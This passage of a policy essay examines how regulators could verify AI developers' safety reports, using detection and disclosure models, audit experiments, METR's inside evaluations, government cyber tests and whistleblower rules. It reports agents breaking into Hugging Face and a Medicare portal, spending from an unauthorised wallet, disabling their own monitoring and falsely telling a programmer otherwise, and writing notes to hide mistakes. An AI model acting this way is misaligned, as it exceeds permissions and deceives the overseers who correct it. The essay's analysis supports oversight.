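| Governance | Which uses are forbidden? Who has access? What happens when a model behaves in a worrying way? |

Another question is what proportion of changes to a developer's training process a human expert reviews. If that proportion fell from 90 percent to 10 percent in a year, people would be checking far less of the work that shapes the next model, but customers using the current model would notice no difference.

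Charnock and colleagues want developers to answer every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changes significantly. They prefer this to a report with each new model, which could leave out research that doesn't lead to a release.

They also accept that outsiders would struggle to verify the answers, but they think developers have little incentive to mislead, because the reports create a written record that a regulator can use if a claim turns out to be false. The record is useful only if someone discovers the false claim, and when the claim is about how a developer uses its own models internally, that person would usually have to be an employee.

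### A simple model of detection

A short calculation gives a rough idea of how much the number of witnesses matters. Let *a* be the chance that the regulator finds a violation by itself, *n* the number of people who know enough to report it, and *c* the chance that each of them does. The chance that the regulator learns of the violation is then

p = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − c)^n

The regulator misses the violation with probability 1 − a, and all *n* people keep quiet with probability (1 − c)^n. The violation stays hidden only if both happen, so the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − c)^n. The formula assumes that each person decides independently, and all the inputs below are invented.

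Suppose a mall breaks a rule in a way that 1,000 sellers notice, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it. The regulator has a 5 percent chance of finding it on its own. The chance that every seller keeps quiet is 0.995^1000, or about 0.007, so *p*, the chance that the regulator learns of the violation, is about 0.99.

Suppose a frontier developer breaks a rule and five employees know. Each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, ten times the figure for a seller. The chance that all five keep quiet is 0.95^5, or about 0.77, and *p* is only about 0.26.

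A company that cares only about money will break the rule if it gains more than *p* times the fine. To offset a gain of $10 million, the fine therefore has to be $10 million divided by *p*, which is about $10 million for the mall and $38 million for the developer. The table shows results for other inputs.

| Case | n | c | a | p | Fine that offsets a $10 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mall | 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.99 | $10 million |
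| Developer | 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.26 | $38 million |
| Developer whose staff are readier to report | 5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.69 | $15 million |
| Developer with a much stronger regulator | 5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.61 | $16 million |
| Developer where 50 employees know | 50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.93 | $11 million |
| Developer where nobody knows | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | $200 million |

The regulator's ability hardly matters for the mall. Raising *a* from 0.05 to 0.5 increases *p* by less than half a percentage point, because the sellers would almost certainly have reported the violation anyway. The same change more than doubles the chance of catching the developer. This may be why a METI team with seven posts can supervise some of the world's largest companies, and why a team of that size would achieve much less with AI developers.

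The existing penalties look weak by this measure. SB 53's maximum of 1 million dollars per violation, multiplied by 0.26, offsets a gain of only about 260,000 dollars. The EU's maximum fine for Aldwick, the invented company with 20 billion dollars in revenue, would offset a gain of about 160 million dollars. The model leaves out lawsuits and damage to reputation, which companies also care about, but these too depend on somebody finding out about the violation.

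The assumption of independence probably makes both results too high. If all the sellers fear the same retaliation, they may all keep quiet. With a 50 percent chance of that happening, the mall's *p* falls from 0.99 to about 0.52. Five employees on one team have the same manager and have probably discussed whether the event was serious, so if one decides it isn't worth reporting, the others may well agree.

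The result for the developer depends most on how many people know about the failing. Large developers have thousands of employees, and a failing that 50 of them know about is nearly as hard to hide as one on a mall. But a developer can restrict sensitive results to a small team. As AI agents take over more of the testing and programming, there may be no human witness, and then *p* is no higher than the regulator's own 5 percent chance of finding the failing.

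### Would a developer report its own failings?

A developer might reveal its failings even if no one else was likely to reveal them. Economists have suggested two reasons, one that depends on customers and one that depends on fines.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that customers should treat a seller's silence as bad news. Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model has low lifetime costs. A sensible customer wonders what the salesman chose not to show.

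Suppose every AI developer tests its model and gets a safety score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. A developer may keep its score secret but can't publish a false one. If all of them keep quiet, the public assumes that each has the average score of 50, so every developer with a higher score gains by publishing it. The public then realises that the silent ones scored below 50 and assumes an average of 25. Now every developer above 25 gains by publishing, and the assumed average falls to 12.5. This continues until every developer with a score above zero gains by publishing, even if no law requires it.

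The argument works only if customers can verify what a company publishes. A mall that advertises a 10 percent fee can't easily charge 15 percent, because sellers would see the higher fee on their bills. But outsiders can't repeat a safety test on a model they have no access to. If a developer that scores 20 can claim 80 without anyone finding out, the public has little reason to believe a developer that actually scored 80, and that developer gains nothing by publishing its score.

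Customers must also know that the company has something to disclose. If half the developers never ran the test, a developer that didn't run it looks the same as one hiding a bad score, so customers can't assume the worst. If every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely, developers that scored below about 41 do better by keeping quiet, because customers will treat them as if they had scored about 41. A law requiring every developer to run the same test would remove this excuse, as long as outsiders could verify the scores.

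A developer may also have good reasons for secrecy. SB 53 lets developers redact details that would help an attacker, so a gap in a published report might reflect strong security or an embarrassing result. Customers also have to care enough to punish silence, and a company choosing a model to write its software may care more about code quality than about whether the developer has published its near misses.

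METI treated low numbers at Rakuten and LY Corporation as a bad sign, but it had other evidence to compare them with. A regulator without such evidence would have to either trust a low number or doubt it without specific grounds.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when an offender will confess in order to pay a smaller fine. In their model, an authority examines people with probability *p* and fines anyone it catches an amount *s*. Someone who reports the offence pays a fine *r* instead, and the authority doesn't examine them. An offender who cares only about the expected cost will report if

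r ≤ p × s

If the chance of getting caught, *p*, is 0.26 and the fine is 38 million dollars, the developer will confess as long as confessing costs no more than about 10 million. If *p* is 0.05, it will confess only if confessing costs less than about 2 million.

Kaplow and Shavell show that the authority does best by setting *r*, the fine for those who confess, equal to *p*, the chance of being examined, times *s*, the fine for those who are caught. The average fine for offending is then the same as it would be without self-reporting, so the same number of people offend, but the authority saves the expense of examining those who confess and only has to examine some of those who don't. If *p* falls to zero, an offender has no reason to pay any fine, so when a government relies on self-reporting because it can't inspect, offenders lack the main reason to report.

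For an AI developer, *r* also includes the bad publicity, lawsuits and delayed releases that may follow a confession. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, followed the company's own announcement of its part in the Hugging Face attack. A legislature can lower the fine for companies that report themselves but has little control over the publicity.

Kaplow and Shavell also assume that the largest possible fine is at least as large as the harm, which they say rules out the case in which the authority does best by examining everyone. But the harm from an AI catastrophe could exceed the value of everything the developer owns, so for the most dangerous AI models, their reasoning may favour checking every developer over trusting any of them to confess.

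Finally, unlike offenders in the model, a developer may not know what it has done, and it partly controls how much it finds out. If every worrying result must be reported, a manager has a reason to order fewer tests. Charnock and colleagues mention a similar danger, that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely.

### Who noticed OpenAI's incidents, and when

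OpenAI often didn't know what its own agents had done. By mid-October 2026, it had described 19 cases of misbehaviour on a public web page. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June, but that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. The four newest cases all happened in June, and OpenAI didn't learn of three of them until August or September.

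The table compares five episodes from 2026.

| Episode | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents fill a disused German wiki with messages | Spring | Before outsiders did | 4 September, from independent researchers |
| An agent breaks into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September, from OpenAI |
| An agent pays with a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use | 26 June | September | October, from OpenAI |
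| Agents break into Hugging Face | From 10 July | 19 and 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| An agent switches off security alerts | 3 October | By 20 October | 20 October, from OpenAI |

During an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to find out about medical spending. The agent tried to get data from a portal that researchers use to look up statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked access to some of the data, the agent got around the restriction and read files that were not public. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

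Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released by the Australian government to show how long news of the breach took to reach the government and the public. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a search through billions of past test and training runs. OpenAI emailed the government 29 days later, using an address where members of the public can report security flaws, and nobody at the responsible agency read the email until the next afternoon. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, three months after the breach, and the public heard five days later.

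In the meantime, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles on 1 September and didn't mention the breach, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). Altman may not have known about it yet. IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

If California's limit of 15 days from discovery had applied, the government would have heard about the breach by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. That would still have been ten weeks after the breach, because most of the delay came before OpenAI discovered it.

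Some OpenAI employees saw warning signs before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, but didn't realise how serious the signs were. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one of its teams noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging messages with others and gaining access to the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity brought down an internal system, and the security staff who repaired it didn't know what the other team had seen. OpenAI restarted its tests, and the agents were in Hugging Face's systems within days.

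Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July and its staff linked the alarm to the break-in the next day. According to California's complaint, OpenAI instead learned of the attack from Hugging Face. In both accounts, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did.

In the detection model, the employees who saw the messages in May would hardly count towards *n*. They had seen part of the problem but couldn't have told a regulator that it might lead to an attack on another company. Stronger whistleblower protection would not have helped, because nobody knew there was anything to report.

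OpenAI knew that agents had been posting on a German wiki and kept quiet about it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by agents on DSEwiki, a site for German software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Someone had deleted the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the site's edit history.

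According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI later said it hadn't disclosed the episode because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. Rakuten's narrow definition of a complaint had much the same effect. OpenAI's reasoning may have been sincere, but outsiders could judge it only because the agents had left their messages on a public website.

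Developers learn most of what they know about their agents from automatic monitoring, and in October agents weakened that monitoring. On 3 October, an agent was repairing a testing system. Someone had told it earlier in the task not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history, and it treated this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

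In another case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent moving a program to a new system removed the program's monitoring to match the example it was copying, then told the programmer that it hadn't. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other agents start software with monitoring switched off. The company is still investigating whether the agents took their instructions too literally or tend to evade monitoring.

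OpenAI published both cases on 20 October, about two weeks after they happened and much faster than it had reported the June incidents. But the agent had given false information to the programmer, who was the person best placed to notice the missing monitor. If an employee had believed the agent, they could have honestly signed a report saying that monitoring was working.

### Other ways outsiders can find out

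Sellers on an online mall can't see everything either, because nobody outside the company can check its algorithms. If Amazon changed its ranking formula so that a seller's products dropped from third place to fifth, the seller might blame the season or a competitor. The calculation for the mall therefore applies much better to a closed account or a higher fee than to a subtle change to the algorithm. Still, the seller would see its sales fall and could ask why, and if many sellers asked at once, METI would have a reason to investigate.

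Outsiders can in some ways examine a released model more closely than they can examine an online mall. A researcher can give a public model thousands of dangerous requests and publish how often it complied, without the developer's permission. Sellers can't test how a mall's search results would change under a different formula. If a developer publishes the weights, as the invented company Corvane does, outsiders can study the model on their own computers for as long as they like.

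This is a strong objection to the claim that every part of AI safety is hidden from outsiders. A regulator could use outside tests of released models much as METI uses sellers' complaints, to catch developers whose safeguards don't work as described. But these tests cover only the models that developers release. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and it was running with fewer safeguards than the public versions. Testing OpenAI's public models could not have shown what this one was doing.

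Developers also disclose failures that nobody else could have found. One of OpenAI's reports concerns GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents write themselves summaries during long tasks so that they can continue later. During training, when no customer or regulator would have seen them, many of these summaries included instructions to hide mistakes from the user. The company says it publishes such cases so that others can investigate the same problems and test its explanations (IT-Online, *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*, 2026).

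Google acknowledged in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems without permission during a safety test in May, Mynavi News reports. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases of their agents entering outside systems, according to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026).

These disclosures are evidence against the bleakest reading of the detection model, in which a developer reveals nothing it could hide. But much of OpenAI's openness came after others had exposed problems. After the Hugging Face attack, it began the search that uncovered the Medicare breach, and it promised regular reports the day after the researchers published their findings on the wiki. Global News notes that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties had reported them. This is roughly what Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts,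 since a company that expects outsiders to find more has more reason to disclose problems first. The timing would also fit if OpenAI had simply been shocked by what its agents had done.

The company also decides which cases to publish. Its disclosure framework is voluntary, as Forlini (2026) points out in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. The framework prioritises new kinds of misbehaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. This makes sense for researchers, who learn little from the fiftieth example of a familiar fault, but a regulator would want to know that there had been 50. OpenAI warns that the reports don't show how often such behaviour occurs. Amazon's complaint counts have many faults, but they show whether complaints are rising.

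Independent lists of incidents can also miss serious failings. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, kept by the evaluation organisation METR, relies mostly on what companies have made public, so it can't rule out much more serious cases that the companies didn't report or didn't catch.

When an agent breaks into someone else's systems, the victims can sometimes raise the alarm, as sellers on a mall do. Hugging Face, an AI software company, announced its break-in six days after the agents began targeting it. The Australian agency that runs the Medicare portal noticed nothing in the 12 weeks before OpenAI's email, and the government is now investigating why.

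## Ways to check what a developer reports

A regulator that can't expect outsiders to notice a false report needs another way to learn what happens inside the company. It can send people in to look or make it safer for employees to speak up. The most familiar way to send people in is an outside audit.

### Audits that the company pays for

Illinois will require a yearly outside audit from January 2028. An auditor can read internal documents, interview staff and repeat tests to compare a developer's report with its records. But if the developer hires and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it, because the developer can hire someone else the next year if it dislikes the result.

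Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Starting in 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the factory's waste water and smoke, and sent the results to the state's pollution regulator. The rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certificate for filing a false report.

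Plants paid an average of only 24,000 rupees (about $500) for an audit, although doing one properly cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Many auditors apparently skipped some measurements and made up the numbers.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half of them, chosen at random, were audited under new rules for two years, and the rest stayed under the old system. The last column of the table shows the audits that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires of very large online platforms.

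| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, by lot | The platform |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The platform |
| Fee | Whatever the two agree, on average 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees on average | Whatever the two agree, but it can't depend on the result |
| Longest run with one client | 3 years | New draw each year | 10 years |
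| Random re-checks of the auditor's work | None | 20 percent of readings | None |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year | None |

For the re-checks, engineers from independent colleges visited the plant unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year the auditor's fee depended on how closely the two sets of readings agreed. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

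Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that a plant was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than a very clean result. The new rules cut the rate of false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the reform changed how existing auditors behaved rather than just replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

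The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest plants cut the most. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and it kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so honest audits gave those plants the most reason to cut pollution. An honest audit under a law like SB 53 might find weak safeguards that break no rule, and the developer would have much less reason to fix them.

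The experiment tested the changes as a package, so its results don't show how much each one contributed, although some weaker evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. About three in ten plants filed no audit, and the new rules didn't significantly change that share. Auditors also arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters properly just for the day. A developer could similarly put its best monitoring on the projects it expects an auditor to see.

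### What the Digital Services Act adds, and what it leaves out

The EU's Digital Services Act resembles Japan's Platform Transparency Act in form more closely than any AI law does. The European Commission designates online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must assess every year how its service could cause systemic harm, such as harm to elections or children, and take measures against those risks. It must then pay for an independent audit and publish the auditor's report. If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, it must adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't.

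A platform therefore no longer judges its own measures alone, as Amazon largely does in its reports to METI, but it chooses its auditor. The auditor must not have done other work on the same subject for the platform in the previous 12 months. This rule is sensible, but Gujarat had a stricter limit on how long an auditor could serve one client, and 29 percent of audits there still produced false reports. Nobody randomly repeats the European auditors' work, so there is no comparable figure for how often they are wrong.

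Large accounting firms have more reputation to lose than a small pollution auditor in Surat. That may help, but credit rating agencies also had reputations to lose. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies rating the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

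European auditors also have a harder task than pollution auditors, who compare a number with a legal limit. Under the Digital Services Act, an auditor must judge whether a platform's measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and two honest auditors could easily disagree. An auditor of a safety framework would face the same difficulty, or a greater one if the developer had promised only to "consider" outside testing.

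If a state copied the Gujarat experiment for Aldwick, the invented developer with $20 billion in revenue, it would charge Aldwick a fee, draw an evaluator by lot and have a government laboratory repeat one in five of the evaluator's tests. The state would have difficulty finding enough evaluators, because few organisations can test a frontier model well, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms to draw from in the first year. A second difficulty is that the result of a test, such as one for help with making a pathogen, depends on how skilfully the tester questions the model. If the state paid evaluators for agreeing with its own laboratory, the evaluators and the laboratory might settle on the same weak method.

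Another way to test an evaluator is to secretly change something and see whether the evaluator reports it, a theoretical proposal by Rahman that Duflo and colleagues mention. For example, a regulator could arrange for Aldwick's engineers to switch off monitoring on one harmless task. If the evaluator then reported complete monitoring, the regulator would know the report was wrong.

### Evaluators inside the company

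The evaluation organisation METR has had much deeper access to Anthropic than an ordinary auditor would, to examine how much the company's AI was speeding up its own AI research. If each model helps to build the next one sooner, developers and governments have less time to check whether each is safe. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic had set itself a threshold, the point at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then the company planned to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development.

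In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research but had probably not yet doubled its speed (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR then spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It saw unreleased models' benchmark scores, which almost nobody outside the company had seen.

On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The figure based on benchmark scores was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's best guess was that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from AI.

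In a separate review, METR read both the public and private versions of the August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

Anthropic's August statement may still have been true. If progress doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, then AI alone made research about 1.7 times as fast, which is below the company's threshold. A statement that AI hadn't yet doubled the speed of research could be correct and still leave readers thinking progress was slower than it was, much as Rakuten's complaint count was correct by its own definition. METR's Ajeya Cotra read the evidence differently and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had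 met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models.

Outsiders could hardly have corrected the August report. As the blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, people could still argue from public models alone that the pace hadn't changed. The change became clear only once the scores of internal models were added to the graph. Even METR's team, which studies this question, had not expected a large acceleration.

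Not all of METR's evidence was strong. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the small sample, the company's framing of the questions and the difficulty of judging such things. It found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The November estimate rests more on benchmark scores, which are harder to exaggerate but cover only tasks with clear answers.

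Readers can't check the rest because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most convincing. METR accepts that the public has to rely too much on its judgement. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

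Developers don't have to keep this much secret. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no company had withheld anything important to its conclusions. But the report was about the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes, and information about that may be less valuable to keep secret than information about how to speed up research.

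Checks that rely on inside access can also be quick. METR announced on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March. After the October incidents at OpenAI, the claim a regulator most needs to check is probably that a developer's monitoring works.

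METR takes no payment for its assessments, so it avoids the worst of the problem in Gujarat, but developers give it free use of their models for its research. It also needs their permission to assess them. Anthropic invited METR and decided what it could publish, and a developer with more to hide could choose not to invite anyone.

### Government testing

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models itself rather than depending on a developer's account of what they can do. In December 2026 it published the results of its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AI agents had to take control of the company's research systems, and the designers had not planted any way in.

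| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times and costs, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs. If a developer had reported that either Astra model couldn't break into a well-defended network by itself, officials would have had good grounds to challenge that claim.

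Twelve runs of such a test cost about $2,000 at the median price, but building the network took the institute five months. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. Now that a model has succeeded, the test shows little about how much better the next one is, unless speed and cost are adequate measures.

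The result also has limits. The institute tested the models with their safeguards off, on a small network with no security staff watching. A mistake in the network's set-up, which the institute will correct in the next version, let the models reach internal services that they should first have had to break into. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but thought the newest models could perhaps already break into some British company networks unaided.

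The centre also expects open-weight models with similar abilities during 2027, because such models have trailed the best ones by four to six months. A yearly review like METI's would be too slow, because anyone might be able to download an equally capable model before the evaluation came out.

Government tests can go wrong in a more serious way. The UK AI Security Institute describes an exercise on 28 July, with seven models and 122 runs, in which agents strayed from their task. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that in ten of the runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Most of these ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the others involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute ran the Zero Energy test without an internet connection.

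Even a perfect test of a model would leave much of a developer's report unchecked, including who has access to the weights, how often agents have escaped during training, and whether managers ignored a warning.

### Protection for employees

Employees know some of the facts needed to check what a developer reports. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting problems, or to stop them by contract. The protection applies when an employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. The employee can report to the Attorney General, to federal authorities or to someone inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel and tell the employee every month what they are doing about the report.

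| | Japan's Platform Transparency Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Businesses and other users of the platform | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they can report | That the platform is neglecting its duties | A violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |
| What happens if the company retaliates | METI can recommend that it stop | The employee can sue |

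California's remedy is stronger but covers only staff whose job is safety, whereas Japan protects every seller. In California, an engineer who repairs a server and finds that AI agents have been using it to exchange messages may not be protected.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies as a whistleblower and weakened protections that critics had sought. "Illusion" is too strong, because California's general labour law already protects any employee who tells the government about a suspected violation of a statute. The narrower eligibility matters most when nobody has broken the law, and the most worrying thing an engineer sees at work could be legal because SB 53 sets no minimum standard for safeguards.

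In the previous section's detection model, the regulator's chance of learning of a violation rises from 0.26 to 0.69 when all five employees become more willing to report. If the protection works for just two of them, the chance rises only to about 0.48.

A legislature could extend the protection to all staff and contractors with little downside. The Attorney General would receive more mistaken reports, and some from employees with a grudge, but could treat them as a reason to ask questions, as METI does with sellers' complaints.

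### "Trust but verify" in California

California considered most of these checks before it passed SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier and stricter bill. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach but took no position on any particular bill.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers hold most of the evidence about frontier models and share little of it in some important areas, such as safety practices and testing before release. They say the state should therefore require developers to publish more and make sure that someone independent can test what they publish. They cite the history of consumer products and the energy industry to support independent testing. They also recommend protecting whistleblowers, collecting reports of harm after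 release, and creating a "safe harbor" for outside evaluators, which would prevent developers from suing researchers who test their models in good faith or cutting off their access.

SB 53 adopted the publication duties, the incident reports and a version of the whistleblower protection. Developers must state how far they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. The law left out the safe harbor, so a researcher who finds that a model's safeguards don't work as the developer described may still risk losing their account.

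In a Carnegie report published in November 2026, Ziosi and twelve co-authors defend the law as a way out of a dilemma. If legislators act too early, they may lock in bad rules, and if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. A reporting law produces evidence for better rules later. California's choices will therefore matter well beyond the first year, including which companies it covers, how much detail it demands in safety frameworks and how it sorts incident reports.

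Besides stronger evaluation and better incident information, the Carnegie report recommends that California prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. METR's assessment, published five days earlier, supports this concern but also poses a problem for the report's argument, which depends on having time to collect evidence before acting. If developers make two years of progress in one, a legislature that takes two years to learn from its first law will be writing rules for models that are four years of ordinary progress out of date.

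### The bills in Congress

Three proposals in the United States Congress would go beyond reporting. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the proposals, none of which was law as of 4 December 2026.

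| Proposal | Sponsor or status | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan, revised version | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside developers, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against others, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

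All three would give officials the power to stop a model because it is dangerous, which METI and California's Office of Emergency Services lack. Under the FRONTIER Act, though, officials would have no binding standard to measure a model against. They could adapt quickly to new risks, but developers would find it hard to predict what officials might block.

The MONITOR Act amounts to licensing. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, officials would have to decide before release whether the safeguards were good enough. But approval before release doesn't cover a model the developer never intends to release, such as the research model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

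The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing hidden failings because evaluators working inside the company could reach such a model. They could see near misses as they happened and wouldn't need an invitation. Liability would give developers a reason to take care even where no rule banned the conduct, though it would still come after the harm. Most of the draft's measures wouldn't start until 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin around July 2028.

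KSL reports that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, both support outside evaluators. Amodei has called for placing them inside the leading laboratories and named METR as a suitable one, and Altman supports giving them access like an employee's. But a developer that picks its own evaluator can also set the terms of the evaluation, as Anthropic did with its redactions. The Trump administration has encouraged the companies to police themselves on safety, which makes a strong federal law less likely in the near future.

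### Secrets, security, cost and skill

Developers have a fair case on trade secrets. If METR had published exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research, competitors could have copied it, and the acceleration that worries METR would have spread. But that doesn't justify withholding the details from the regulator. The EU's AI Office already receives model reports without the redactions that California permits. A regulator could read all of METR's evidence and publish a short opinion on whether it supports the conclusions. The public would still have to trust the regulator, but the regulator would have legal duties and wouldn't need the developer's permission to speak.

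Every outsider with access is another target for thieves and spies. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. The risk is smaller if evaluators work on the developer's own computers, because there is no second copy of the weights to steal. Ten vetted evaluators add little risk at a company with thousands of employees.

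Cost is a weak objection to checking the largest companies. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months for its whole programme, less than 0.4 percent of Aldwick's yearly revenue. The objection is much stronger for Birchmoor, the invented laboratory with $30 million in revenue and a dangerous model. Paying for a resident team of evaluators could ruin Birchmoor, but a government laboratory that had already built its tests could run them on Birchmoor's model for a few thousand dollars.

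A shortage of skilled officials is harder to deal with, because developers can outbid governments for them. A government could borrow staff from outside, as METI did with young lawyers, or pay organisations like METR to do some of the work. Either way it should expect mistakes, since even the British institute and METR underestimated how fast AI was advancing. They found their errors by running the test or looking at the data, so a regulator with modest forecasting skill and good access may do better than an expert one that only reads reports.
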